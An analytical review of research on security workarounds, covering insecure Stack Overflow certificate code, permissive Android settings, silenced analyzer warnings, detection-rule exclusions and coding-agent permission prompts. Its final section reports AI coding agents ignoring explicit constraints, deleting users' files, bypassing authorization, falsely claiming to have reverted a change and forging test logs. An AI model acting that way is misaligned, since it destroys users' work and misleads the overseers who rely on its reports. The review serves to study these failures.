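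Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove where the code came from, because a third site could have supplied both Stack Overflow and the apps. They argue that Stack Overflow is the most likely source because it is the most popular developer forum and because snippets with more views appeared in more apps. Among insecure answers, the quarter that matched the most apps averaged 11,915 views, compared with 7,805 for the quarter that matched the fewest. But code that many people need would attract more views and appear in more apps even if nobody copied it.

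Developers who rely on Stack Overflow may differ from those who read manuals, for example by having less experience or less time, and either could lead to insecure code. In 2016, Yasemin Acar and colleagues avoided this problem by running an experiment in which developers did not choose their source of information. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, give the sample as 54 students and professional Android developers, alongside a separate survey of 295 developers. Naiakshina and colleagues write that each participant received a partly built Android app and an assigned source of information. The four tasks involved storing data, using an encrypted web connection, communicating between app components and setting permissions. Participants assigned to Stack Overflow wrote less secure code.

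This experiment is the best evidence that using Stack Overflow can make code less secure. It involved only a few short tasks in a laboratory, so it can't show how much of the insecure code in real apps is due to the site. Fischer and colleagues also cite it as showing that developers prefer working code to secure code, which would make a quick bypass attractive wherever they found it.

Naiakshina and colleagues found that developers can leave out a protection even when no one has given them bad advice. They gave 20 computer science students a working day to write the registration and login code for a social network, and told half of them to store the passwords securely. The students who did not get that instruction stored them in plain text. Half of each group used Spring, which includes ready-made code for storing passwords safely, but this didn't help students who never thought to use it.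 The study was small and looked at protections that were left out, not disabled, but it suggests that removing insecure answers from Stack Overflow would not solve the problem by itself. Many developers focus on getting their code to work first and think about security only if someone asks them to.

### Can readers tell good answers from bad ones?

Stack Overflow gives readers several signs of quality, including votes, the author's reputation score and the accepted mark. Chen and colleagues tested whether any of these distinguishes secure answers from insecure ones. They extracted 25,855 Java snippets that appeared to use security libraries. This was too many to read, so they kept code that appeared on the site at least twice in similar form and labelled 8,690 snippets by hand. Most were irrelevant, and the rest came from 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

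Insecure answers had a mean score of 14, compared with 5 for secure answers. The researchers conclude that insecure answers attract more attention and that voting doesn't help readers find secure ones. The second conclusion is sound, but the gap in scores is misleading. The difference was not significant in a test of the scores' ranks rather than their means (p = 0.97). A few very popular insecure answers probably account for most of the gap. In the earlier Android data, Fischer and colleagues found mean scores of 4.4 for insecure answers and 4.8 for secure ones.

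Threads with insecure answers did have significantly more views, but the difference was tiny. The researchers measured it with Cliff's delta:

δ = P(insecure has more) − P(secure has more)

The delta for views was 0.10. This means that if we randomly pair an insecure answer with a secure one and ignore ties, the insecure answer's thread has more views about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

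The accepted mark was no more useful, since askers had accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones. The answerer's reputation helped a little at most. Users with a reputation of 20,000 or more, whom the site trusts to edit other people's posts, wrote 208 of the answers, and 71 of those (34%) were insecure. People earn reputation on any subject, so a high score may reflect expertise unrelated to security.

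An accepted answer on Stack Overflow is one that satisfied the asker. *An Empirical Study of Developers' Discussions about Security Challenges of Different Programming Languages* (2021) notes that about 70% of questions there receive one and infers that discussion often succeeds. It does succeed for askers who want an error to go away, but an answer can achieve that by disabling the check that raised the error.

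The same 2021 paper overgeneralizes Chen's result, that almost 45% of the answers were insecure, by presenting it as a finding about security answers on Stack Overflow in general. The figure covers only Java answers whose code appears more than once on the site, and it varies widely by subject. Of the 505 answers about certificates and encrypted connections, 355 (70%) were insecure, compared with only 6% of those about public-key encryption.

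The 70% covers more than disabled checks, because Chen and colleagues also counted an answer as insecure if it used an outdated version of TLS or an outdated cipher. Some of these choices looked reasonable when people wrote the answers. For example, TLS 1.0 was ordinary practice in 2009. Of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009, six accepted all certificates, six used MD5 and four used TLS 1.0. The researchers say these practices were discovered to be broken in 2011 and 2012, although accepting every certificate was never a safe way to run a finished app.

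Other users correct some bad answers but not others. An accepted answer from 2011 recommended DES, an obsolete encryption method. Commenters pointed out the weakness, and someone added a secure answer in 2013. The largest insecure group in Chen's data contained 32 near-identical pieces of code that accept all certificates. One of the answers warned readers not to use the code in a finished product, six others had a comment about the danger, and the remaining 25 had no warning. Askers had accepted 13 of the 32 answers. Part of the repetition comes from the reputation system, which gives people points for pasting the same code under many questions.

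Warnings may also do little once people have found code that works. Fischer and colleagues found that snippets with security warnings in the comments, which included the empty trust manager, appeared in more apps than those without. Popular code attracts more comments as well as more users, so this doesn't show that warnings encourage copying, but they did not stop the code from being popular.

### What has changed since?

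All of these results are old. The apps in Fischer's study date from 2015 and 2016, before Android let developers trust a test certificate through a settings file, and the answers in Chen's end in 2017. Stack Overflow users can also edit old answers, so the posts may have changed since they were studied.

Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, tested whether such changes matter by repeating six security studies of Stack Overflow on newer data. Four gave significantly different results. The most encouraging change was in Python, where the share of questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1% in the original study's 2018 data to 4.9% in 2022 data. The share of accepted answers with insecure code fell from 9.8% to 2.2%.

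This apparently large improvement may not extend to disabled certificate checks. Snippets in the closest category, insecure connections, fell from 624 to 276, but the total number of snippets that met the study's criteria also fell, from 529,054 to 239,575. Insecure connections therefore made up about 0.12% of snippets in both years. The number of snippets with another weakness, code injection, more than doubled.

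The old Java answers have hardly changed. Jallow and Bugiel could not rerun Fischer's study because parts of the software no longer worked, so they looked for the original snippets. They traced 2,370, of which 687 had been insecure in 2016. By 2023, users had fixed nine of the insecure ones. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few people have the specialist knowledge to correct this kind of code. The Java and Python results aren't directly comparable, because the Python replication covers a new collection of answers, including recent ones. The Java check follows only old snippets, so it doesn't show whether newer answers are better or whether apps still contain the insecure code.

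The same data give a rough idea of how often comments lead to fixes. Jallow and Bugiel classified about 4 million comments, 8% of the total, as relevant to security, and the share has been rising. Of the 3.1 million posts with such comments, only about 98,000 (3%) also had an edit whose description mentioned security. The true share is probably higher because more than two-thirds of code edits have no description. Still, users often seem to point out a problem without anyone changing the code, so developers who skip the comments copy it unfixed.

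Developers now put many of these questions to AI assistants. Jallow and Bugiel mention this as a possible reason why people post less new code on Stack Overflow, but it can't be the whole reason, because their figures show Java and JavaScript snippets declining from 2018 and ChatGPT did not launch until November 2022.

None of these studies tested whether AI assistants repeat the forum's advice. They might, since the training data of a model that learned from public code would contain many copies of the empty trust manager. But the data would also contain the warnings, and the model's developers may have trained it to mention risks. The 70% figure for Java certificate answers therefore can't be used as an estimate for an assistant.

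Researchers could test this by giving assistants the original questions and counting how often they suggest disabling the check and how often they warn against it. Some of the questions would need to mention a test server, because disabling the check is much less dangerous there. To learn what developers then do with the advice, researchers would need an experiment like Acar's, with an AI assistant as one of the assigned sources. Bad answers would be harder to find and count than they were on Stack Overflow, because most conversations with assistants are private. Other users also can't vote on those answers or correct them.

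## What do code and settings show that posts do not?

A developer who gets a bypass from an AI assistant in a private chat leaves no post, but researchers can still find the bypass if it goes into a published app or a public repository. Code and settings therefore cover many people who never asked for help in public, although they usually don't show why a developer added a particular line.

### Android turns the bypass into a setting

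After researchers found in 2012 that some apps accepted any certificate, they looked for ways to give Android developers what they wanted without custom code. Tendulkar and Enck (2014), in *An Application Package Configuration Approach to Mitigating Android SSL Vulnerabilities*, started from forum posts they had read in January 2013. Some developers were replacing the standard certificate check because they had a self-signed certificate, a certificate from an authority Android didn't yet trust, or one certificate for several servers. Others didn't understand the certificate error and only wanted to get rid of it.

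Tendulkar and Enck proposed moving these choices into the manifest, the file in which every Android app declares its basic properties. Android's build tools already marked test versions of an app as "debuggable" and removed the mark from release versions. Under the proposal, Android would accept any certificate while the mark was present, so the bypass would end automatically at release. This would have helped the developers in Fahl's interviews who forgot to restore the check. The manifest could also list the certificates or authorities that an app should trust. Tendulkar and Enck estimated that 1,889 of 3,302 apps (57%) could have used these settings instead of custom code. Fahl and colleagues made a similar proposal at about the same time, but theirs would also have stopped developers from writing their own checks, which Tendulkar and Enck thought too restrictive.

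In 2016, Android 7 introduced the Network Security Configuration, an optional settings file for an app's connections. Its debug mode is stricter than the one Tendulkar and Enck proposed. According to Android Developers' *Network security configuration*, a test version trusts only the extra authorities the developer lists, and a release version ignores the list. But Android kept the old programming interfaces, so developers could still write a check that accepts everything.

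Android tightened two defaults around the same time. Apps built for Android 7 or later no longer trust certificates the phone's user has installed. Apps built for Android 9 (2018) or later must use HTTPS, which runs over TLS, instead of unencrypted HTTP. Developers can reverse both changes in the settings file.

### Nearly nine in ten, or one in fifteen

Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2021), in *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, collected 1,335,322 free apps and found that 99,212 had such a file. Of those, 88,174 (88.87%) weakened the default. Only 663 apps used the file for certificate pinning, which makes the check stricter. The researchers could not analyze 2,812 of the files because the apps were obfuscated. Among the files they did analyze, about 91% weakened the default.

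An app can have only one of these files, so the 88,174 apps are also 6.6% of all the apps collected. A developer who is happy with the defaults usually won't create a settings file. The defaults are already fairly strict, so there are few reasons to create one except to loosen them. The timing fits this explanation, since few apps had a file until early 2019, shortly after Android 9 began blocking HTTP.

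Both figures are poor estimates of how often developers gave up a protection they had. Most of the 88,174 apps weakened the default by allowing HTTP, but apps built for older versions of Android could use HTTP without any setting. The relevant group is the 565,910 apps built for Android 9 or later. Of these, 84,060 allowed HTTP through the settings file, and another 174,369 used a simpler switch in the manifest, which doesn't require a settings file.

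| Apps counted | Apps that weakened a default | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Apps with a settings file | 88,174 of 99,212 | 89% |
| All apps collected | 88,174 of 1,335,322 | 6.6% |
| Apps built for Android 9 or later, counting the file and the manifest switch | 258,429 of 565,910 | 46% |

The last share would be about 42% if the manifest switch count includes every app that had both. Either way, close to half of the apps subject to the new rule exempted at least some connections from it.

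Most of these settings do not disable certificate checks. Allowing HTTP lets an app connect with no encryption at all, which is a different and arguably larger concession. Oltrogge and colleagues found 8,606 apps that restored trust in user-installed certificates, the setting closest to the certificate problems on Stack Overflow.

### What the settings leave out

Oltrogge and colleagues say it is hard to know why developers chose HTTP. They tested the servers named in the files, found that those for 8,935 apps also supported HTTPS, and concluded that the exemptions were usually unnecessary. "Usually" is too strong, because the 8,935 apps are about a quarter of the 34,246 apps built for Android 9 or later that named particular servers. Another 57,123 allowed HTTP everywhere, so there was no particular server to test. Some servers may also have added HTTPS after the developer wrote the exemption.

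Some of the exemptions were harmless. The most common exempted addresses were "localhost" and its numerical equivalent, which refer to the phone itself, so the traffic never reaches a network. Oltrogge and colleagues suspect that many developers copied these lines from the instructions for a Facebook library.

Copied text can occasionally reveal a motive. In 1,609 apps, the file contained a passage from the documentation of MoPub, an advertising library. The passage allows HTTP everywhere except "example.com", a placeholder the developers had left unchanged. These developers were probably following the instructions for showing ads and may never have seen an error. Oltrogge and colleagues also cite *Towards HTTPS everywhere on Android* (Possemato and Fratantonio, 2020), which examined 16,332 apps and found that several popular libraries require developers to weaken their settings. In such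 cases, the friction comes from a supplier that doesn't support the safeguard, and better error messages for the app's developer would not help.

A permissive setting doesn't prove that the app uses it. Oltrogge and colleagues installed 20 random apps that allowed HTTP and watched their traffic. Thirteen sent user data unencrypted. Most of it was advertising, tracking and debugging data, but a smart home app and a school app sent usernames and passwords. The researchers then tested 20 apps that seemed likely to handle sensitive data, partly because their web addresses contained words like "login". Eleven used HTTP, and all of them exposed login information.

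The debug mode seems to have worked better than the rest of the file. Oltrogge and colleagues found 10,085 apps that used it, but only 41 that trusted the certificate of a traffic-inspection tool in the part of the file that applies to released versions. The true number is probably higher than 41, because the researchers recognized these certificates by name. It is also unclear how many of the 10,085 apps would otherwise have been released with a bypass. Still, this is some evidence that developers will use a safe way to test if they have one.

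Android Developers' *Behavior changes* for Android 17 announces a plan to deprecate the simpler switch in a future release and tells developers to use the settings file instead, where they can name the servers that need HTTP. This might produce narrower exemptions, but the file also lets developers allow HTTP everywhere, and in 2020 more of them did that than named particular servers.

### The old code is still there

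The settings file gave developers an alternative to writing their own certificate checks, but many apps still contained insecure checks. Oltrogge and colleagues ran a static-analysis tool called CryptoGuard on 15,000 random apps and found vulnerable validation code in 5,511 (37%). The code that decides whether to trust a certificate was inadequate in 5,202 apps, and the code that checks the server's name was inadequate in 2,232. Many apps had both problems.

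The 37% is much higher than the 8% from 2012, but this doesn't show that the problem grew. The two studies used different tools, and CryptoGuard doesn't determine whether the vulnerable code ever runs. It also can't distinguish a developer's own code from the libraries in the app, so one bad library could account for many apps whose developers never changed the check.

Google announced in 2016 and 2017 that its app store would block apps with insecure checks. Oltrogge and colleagues tested this by submitting 18 versions of such an app, and the store blocked two. Developers who had written a bypass years earlier therefore had little reason to look at it again, since their app still worked and the store still accepted it.

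### Silenced warnings

Developers who use static analysis leave a similar trace when they silence a warning. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) studied 1,425 open-source Java projects that use FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs. These tools let developers silence warnings in a separate filter file, which can cover many places at once, or with an annotation next to the code. Of these projects, 168 used a filter file, 91 used annotations and 20 used both. Altogether, about one project in six silenced at least one specific kind of warning.

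Most of these exemptions were fairly narrow. In filter files, 76% of entries applied to a single class or method and 12% to a whole project. The exemptions most often covered warnings about style and bad practice. Security warnings made up 4% of the filter entries. Liargkovas and colleagues take this as a sign that developers treat security more seriously, but that doesn't follow without knowing how many security warnings the tools raised.

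To find out why developers silenced warnings, two of the researchers read the code around a sample of each kind and inferred a reason.

| Inferred reason | Filter files (368) | Annotations (340) |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's assumption does not hold for this code | 40% | 34% |
| The code is outside the scope of the analysis, such as generated files | 21% | 11% |
| The code is only for testing | 7% | 16% |
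| The warning is right and the fix is easy, but the developer put it off | 14% | 28% |
| The warning is right, but the fix would be a large job | 13% | 6% |
| The tool misidentified the problem | 5% | 4% |

Liargkovas and colleagues count only the last row as false positives. They conclude that false positives are a minor reason for silencing warnings and that toolmakers should work on clearer reports rather than on accuracy. But this conclusion depends on a narrow definition of a false positive. For example, the tools warn when a Java class defines the standard method `equals` without `hashCode`, which normally goes with it. The researchers describe cases in which `hashCode` was irrelevant and the warning was about something harmless, but they did not count these as false positives because the tool had detected the pattern correctly. If every case in the first three rows counted, the share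 of false positives would be 73% for filter files and 66% for annotations. Those are upper limits, because some of the suggested changes would have improved the code but were not worth the effort.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, list false positives among the common reasons for suppressing warnings, along with misleading messages and poorly configured tools. Part of their evidence comes from 46 student projects in which the students had to say why they had left a warning unfixed. Stated reasons like these are rare in this kind of research, though students may not admit to a teacher that they ran out of time.

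The same study tracked silenced warnings in ten Python projects. Developers usually either removed a silencing comment within a few months or left it in place for a long time, and the number of these comments in each project tended to rise. About half of the comments (50.8%) no longer silenced anything. This can happen when someone fixes the underlying problem, for instance by renaming a badly named class, but leaves the comment behind. Among 1,537 histories, Hu and colleagues also found 59 cases in which a leftover comment may have unintentionally hidden later warnings, at least 184 in total.

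Toolmakers have started to address both warnings silenced without a stated reason and leftover annotations that no longer silence anything. Microsoft (2025) updated its C++ analysis tool to improve the tracking and justification of silenced warnings. Joelsson (2025), in *RFR*, a message on a Java developers' mailing list, quotes a proposal to make the Java compiler warn about annotations that don't silence anything.

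AI agents may also make it harder to tell who decided to silence a warning. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes an agent that reads a warning, decides whether it is a false positive, and then either fixes the code or silences the warning. It classified 30.4% of 1,000 warnings as false positives. The researchers checked its classifications for 291 warnings and judged 91.8% correct. If developers adopt such agents, a silenced warning may record an AI system's judgment that no person has reviewed.

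### Exclusions in security detection rules

The most detailed evidence on how long exemptions last comes from security monitoring. A detection rule is a query that checks each record in a stream of system logs, such as a record of a login or a program starting, and raises an alert when one matches. Real attacks are so rare that most alerts are false alarms or legitimate activity. When a rule produces too many of these alerts, a maintainer can add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule doesn't raise an alert.

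Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. They found 8,234 revisions that changed a rule's logic, spread over 2,355 rules. Maintainers don't label a revision as an exclusion, so the researchers needed a test that could recognize one by comparing two versions of a rule. For each version, they counted three things:

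- *E* is the number of exclusion conditions.
- *V* is the number of values listed in those conditions.
- *S* is the number of conditions that define what the rule looks for.

The test counts a revision as an added exclusion if *S* does not rise and either *E* rises or *E* stays the same while *V* rises. A withdrawal is the reverse. For example, one rule raised an alert when someone deleted important scheduled tasks. It also fired whenever Microsoft's Defender antivirus upgraded itself, because the upgrade deletes and re-adds Defender's tasks. In December 2022 a maintainer added an exclusion, which raised *E* from zero to one and left *S* unchanged. The test requires that *S* not rise because some revisions extend a rule to new activity and add an exclusion only to make the extension usable.

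Maintainers often add an exclusion by extending an existing list, so the test needs to count values as well as conditions. Of the 1,642 added exclusions it found, 503 (31%) were added this way, and comparing only the rules' structure would have missed them.

The test found 304 withdrawals, so maintainers added exclusions 5.4 times as often as they withdrew them. The true ratio may be higher, because the test counts some broadened exclusions as withdrawals. For example, replacing two named programs with a whole folder broadens the exclusion but reduces the number of values. Only 559 of the 2,355 rules had a net change to their exclusions in at least one revision. Of those, 481 ended up with more exclusions than they started with, and 37 ended up with fewer.

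### How reliable is the test?

One of the researchers checked the test by hand on 120 revisions, without seeing the maintainers' explanations. The test had flagged 66 of them. The researcher judged that 48 of these were real exclusions and 10 were not, and could not decide on the other eight. Precision was 0.828 excluding the undecided revisions, and would be 0.73 if none of them were real exclusions.

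The estimated recall of 0.911 is based on very few cases. The rater found four missed exclusions among 35 unflagged revisions, and the researchers scaled these up to the whole collection. In the largest group of unflagged revisions, which has 5,861 members, the rater reached a decision on 13 and found no missed exclusions. If 5% of that group were missed exclusions, recall would be about 0.76, but a sample of 13 would still contain none about half the time. Correcting for the classifier's errors with the reported values gives 1,642 × 0.828 / 0.911, or about 1,490 real exclusions, but the true number could well be a few hundred higher.

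A second rater would have helped, since 27 of the 120 revisions (22.5%) were too unclear to label. But errors of this size would not even out a 5.4 to 1 ratio unless the test also missed withdrawals far more often than additions.

### How long do exemptions last?

An exclusion from last month is still in place partly because nobody has had much time to remove it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran therefore used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study:

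S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

Here S(t) is the share that lasts beyond time t. At each point up to t when a removal occurs, dᵢ is the number removed and nᵢ is the number still under observation just before. Suppose researchers follow 100 exclusions and maintainers remove 10 in the first year. Another 40 are so new that the records end before their second year. That leaves 50, and maintainers remove five of those. The estimated share that lasts two years is 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%. Counting the 85 still in place would give 85%, which is too high because it treats the 40 new ones as if they had lasted two years.

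The researchers could follow 1,584 exclusions, and maintainers had removed 203 of them by April 2026. The estimated share still in force was 96.6% after a month, 89.9% after a year and 86.7% after three years. The true share may be slightly higher, because the method counts an exclusion as removed if maintainers later remove a different one from the same rule. In one rule with 27 exclusions, only three disappeared, and maintainers had replaced each with a different spelling of the same exclusion.

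An earlier study by Long and Evans of the same rules found that maintainers restored a rule's previous logic after a median of 114.5 hours, less than five days. The two results are compatible because the earlier figure covers only changes that maintainers reversed and leaves out every exclusion still in place.

According to Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, exclusions persist because nobody has the task of removing them. When a rule produces many false alarms, someone has to deal with them, and an exclusion is usually the easiest fix. The maintainer can rarely remove the software that triggers the alarms, rewriting the rule takes more work, and deleting it gives up the protection. To remove an exclusion later, a maintainer has to find out what it was for, whether the software still behaves that way and whether anything now depends on it. Nothing prompts anyone to do this, because the exclusion silences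 the alerts and has no expiry date.

This explanation fits the timing of the removals, 76% of which came within a year, but the researchers did not test it directly. The timing also fits another explanation, that many exclusions last because they are correct and the legitimate software still sets off the same false alarm. The study can't separate the two because it has no data on the systems where people run the rules. It also has limited evidence of the maintainers' reasons, since most of the commit messages it could match to an added exclusion don't include one. Only 31% of those messages mention something like a false positive or noise, but that is ten times the rate for revisions that neither added nor withdrew an exclusion, so false alarms clearly prompted many exclusions.

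According to a comment in one rule, organizations that use it should replace a broad exclusion with a list of the exact programs they run. The exclusion was unchanged three and a half years later. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran treat this as the clearest illustration of their argument. But the comment is meant for organizations that download the rule, and any changes they make to their own copies would not appear in the public collection.

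SigmaHQ's maintainers are also not typical developers. They work on security rules, keep a careful public history and respond to reports from many organizations. A false alarm doesn't block their other work the way a certificate error blocks a developer's. In interviews cited by Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 17 professionals at security service providers also described routinely adding exclusions and rarely revisiting them, but they are specialists too. For ordinary developers, the closest evidence is Hu and colleagues' finding that suppressions of Python warnings often stay in the code long after they have stopped having any effect.

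None of these studies covers coding agents. A saved rule that lets an agent run a certain command without asking seems likely to last for the same reason, since the prompt that led the user to write it no longer appears. This is an inference from security practice, and it would be hard to test because many of these rules are in personal settings files that researchers can't see.

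## What do issue trackers show about permission prompts and limits on coding agents?

Researchers can't see coding agent users' personal settings files, but vendors can see some of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Public issue trackers are more useful for learning what happened when an agent did damage. To learn how people handle permission prompts from day to day, researchers also need surveys and vendors' usage data.

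### What users give up to avoid interruptions

A user can approve each action, write an exemption for a class of actions, leave most decisions to a sandbox or an automated reviewer, or grant full access, which disables the limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the differences with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, where the researchers work. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of the actions without approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user who approved actions by hand. Instead, a second AI agent reviewed them, approving 713 and denying seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so there were three interruptions rather than 720. This ratio depends on the work and on how the user has set up the sandbox.

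Trębacz and colleagues write that when the interruptions frustrate people, some switch to full access, some approve commands they don't fully understand, and some write rules that are too broad. A "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI allowed every command that began with the word "python". This seemingly narrow rule allows almost anything in practice, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. One user had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off.

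Anthropic found the same habit among its customers, reporting that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have nearly as broad rules for Python or similar tools. The wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. About 48% of users had effectively stopped the agent from asking about shell commands under the first reading, and about 24% under the second.

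An automated reviewer interrupts people less, but it makes mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, the first version of its reviewer blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions. The company called this a substantial improvement for users who had turned prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved every action carefully.

### What 547 reported failures contain

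Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched GitHub issues for cases where AI coding tools had caused harm during ordinary work. They started with 19 systems and dropped six whose trackers mostly contained interface bugs, local setup errors and other usage problems. The other 13 repositories, including Claude Code's, had 16,586 issues. Three language models voted on whether each issue described a safety failure, which left 789. The lead author and two annotators then read those and confirmed 547, or about 3% of the 16,586.

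After the annotators practiced together on 100 issues, their labels closely matched the lead author's, with kappas of 0.93 and 1.00 on test sets of 30 and 39 issues. However, the labels describe what users reported, and the annotators usually had no session record to check the reports against. The models may also have discarded real failures in the first round.

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures (60%) as high or critical, the top two levels of a five-point scale. "High" covers severe failures that take a lot of manual work to repair, and "critical" covers immediate, irreversible harm. One critical case was a $2,400 bill that built up over six months after Claude Code set up a far larger cloud database than the project needed, so a critical failure is not always a disaster. The 60% is probably higher than the share among all failures, because people have more reason to report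 a severe failure than a minor one.

The table shows the most common kinds of failure. One issue can count under several of them.

| Kind of failure | Issues | Share of the 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Violating an explicit instruction or constraint | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destroying data, code or system files | 134 | 24.5% |
| Authorization bypass | 100 | 18.3% |
| Losing track of earlier constraints or the state of the project | 89 | 16.3% |
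| Claiming without evidence to have done something | 86 | 15.7% |
| Forging evidence, such as a test log | 53 | 9.7% |
| Presenting flawed or unchecked work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |
| Exposing passwords or other sensitive data | 44 | 8.0% |

In one case, a developer told Claude to add new code to a live system without changing any existing code. Claude changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. Claude then reported that it had undone the change when it had not. A permission prompt is poorly suited to catching this kind of failure, because a developer who has asked for new code expects requests to edit files. To notice the problem, the developer would have had to compare each edit with the original instruction.

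More than 65% of the failures happened while the agent was fixing bugs or doing setup and configuration. Bug fixing accounted for 125 of the violated instructions and 77 of the destructive operations, while setup and configuration accounted for 90 and 65. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the risk rises with the agent's freedom to change things, and they recommend stricter sandboxes for these tasks. That may be good advice, but the counts can't establish it because, as they acknowledge, the data contain only failures. If these tasks made up the same share of everything people ask agents to do, they would be no riskier than others.

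The comparison of severity is more informative because it doesn't depend on how common each task is. About 65% of bug-fixing failures and 68% of setup failures were high or critical, compared with fewer than half of those in documentation and optimization. The difference makes sense, since an agent writing documentation has less opportunity to destroy anything. But the comparison includes only 46 documentation failures and 18 optimization failures, and users may not bother to report a minor failure in a bug fix.

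The study's explanations of why agents failed are less reliable. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 244 failures to the agent giving too little weight to the user's instructions. They inferred the causes from the issue text, and some of their supporting quotations are the agent's own apologies. In one, the agent wrote that it had "tried to blame the user". Agents write these explanations afterwards, often in reply to an angry user, and may not identify the real cause. In a closer look at 15 issues, the researchers traced nine to the model and six to the software around it. The distinction matters to vendors because they can change that software without retraining a model, but 15 cases are too few to estimate the split.

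The number of labels the researchers assigned rose from 47 for June 2025 to 100 for July, then varied between 99 and 182 a month until the study ended in January 2026. More people were using coding agents by then, so the increase doesn't show that the agents had become more dangerous.

How Al Hasan and Biswas filtered the issues also limits what their study can show about safety friction. When they narrowed the 789 issues to 547, they removed setup errors, bugs without operational impact and "feature requests framed as safety concerns". Someone who wants fewer prompts, or a way to approve one harmless command permanently, would probably file a feature request. A sandbox that won't start would probably count as a setup error. The six systems they dropped at the start had trackers full of usage problems, where complaints like these would also be common. The data are therefore much better evidence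 of safeguards failing to prevent harm than of safeguards annoying people, and the 12 remaining false refusals don't indicate how often agents refuse harmless requests.

### The file deletions of July 2026

Occasionally a single post records both the friction and the harm. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports losing about 240 GB of files. The user had turned on full access because Codex couldn't create files in its sandbox without running Python scripts. A day later, Codex began deleting files while moving source code to another drive. Another user in the thread lost 700 GB from across the computer after asking Codex to delete unneeded files from a project folder, and accepted part of the blame for having granted full access. A count of destructive operations would include both cases but leave out the sandbox problem that led the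 first user to disable the protection.

On 15 July 2026, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) described further losses. Three developers said that OpenAI's newest model had deleted local files or live data. The next day, Willison (2026) quoted an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions were most common when full access was on and Codex ran without its sandbox or automated review. The model would try to point `$HOME`, a variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, and would then delete the personal folder by mistake.

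OpenAI did not say how many people used full access without losing anything, so we can't tell from the reports alone how much full access raised the risk. The explanation is still convincing because it describes how the harm happened. With the default sandbox on, the same mistake would have led to a blocked command or a permission prompt, because the command reached outside the project folder.

Companies benefit from pointing to a setting that their users chose, but Sottiaux also said that the model should not behave this way even when a user has deliberately turned off the protections, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*. OpenAI promised to guide more people toward safer settings and to add safeguards. Renascence's *OpenAI fixes Codex bug that deleted user files without consent*, which relies on an article in The Decoder, reports that Codex now checks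 what a deletion command will remove. OpenAI also closed off a way for full access to be turned on unintentionally, so some of the people affected may not have chosen to give up the protection.

Other agents have made similar mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a deletion by Claude that also involved a mix-up over a variable. A safety mechanism had earlier switched the session to a different model, which may have contributed to the deletion.

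The few detailed reports from July were enough to start an investigation in which OpenAI found a specific error, whereas a survey would have needed a very large sample to reach even one person affected. But users can often describe only the symptoms. The person who lost 240 GB first noticed that Git, the version control program, had stopped working and that the desktop icons had disappeared. OpenAI had to investigate before it could trace symptoms like these to a variable and a permission setting.

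### Do people read the prompts?

Most permission prompts don't lead to a lost folder or a public complaint, so vendors' usage data are a better source on how people respond to them. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the rate was 97%. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests.

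A high approval rate is weak evidence of approval fatigue. If 97% of requests are harmless, someone who reads each one carefully should approve 97% of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it reviews. The comparison with plans is also inconclusive, since people may reject a plan because they want a different design, not because it is dangerous. Stronger evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which paid testers blocked a clearly dangerous command less often the more prompts they had already seen.

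Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether a broader group recognized the patterns from the interviews. Of the survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions, and the other eight had not noticed agents asking for permission.

Only 48% of survey respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About a third (34%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee found it exhausting to read every request, and another said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a time-saving tool. When the survey asked about attention in general, however, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the 48%.

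Trust also makes people less watchful. Some 57% were more willing to grant a request if they trusted the tool or its maker, and 32% watched an agent less closely once it had worked reliably. Trust is hard to distinguish from fatigue because both lead people to click "approve". One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests. That could reflect a reasonable judgment that the requests were safe, or habit. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants.

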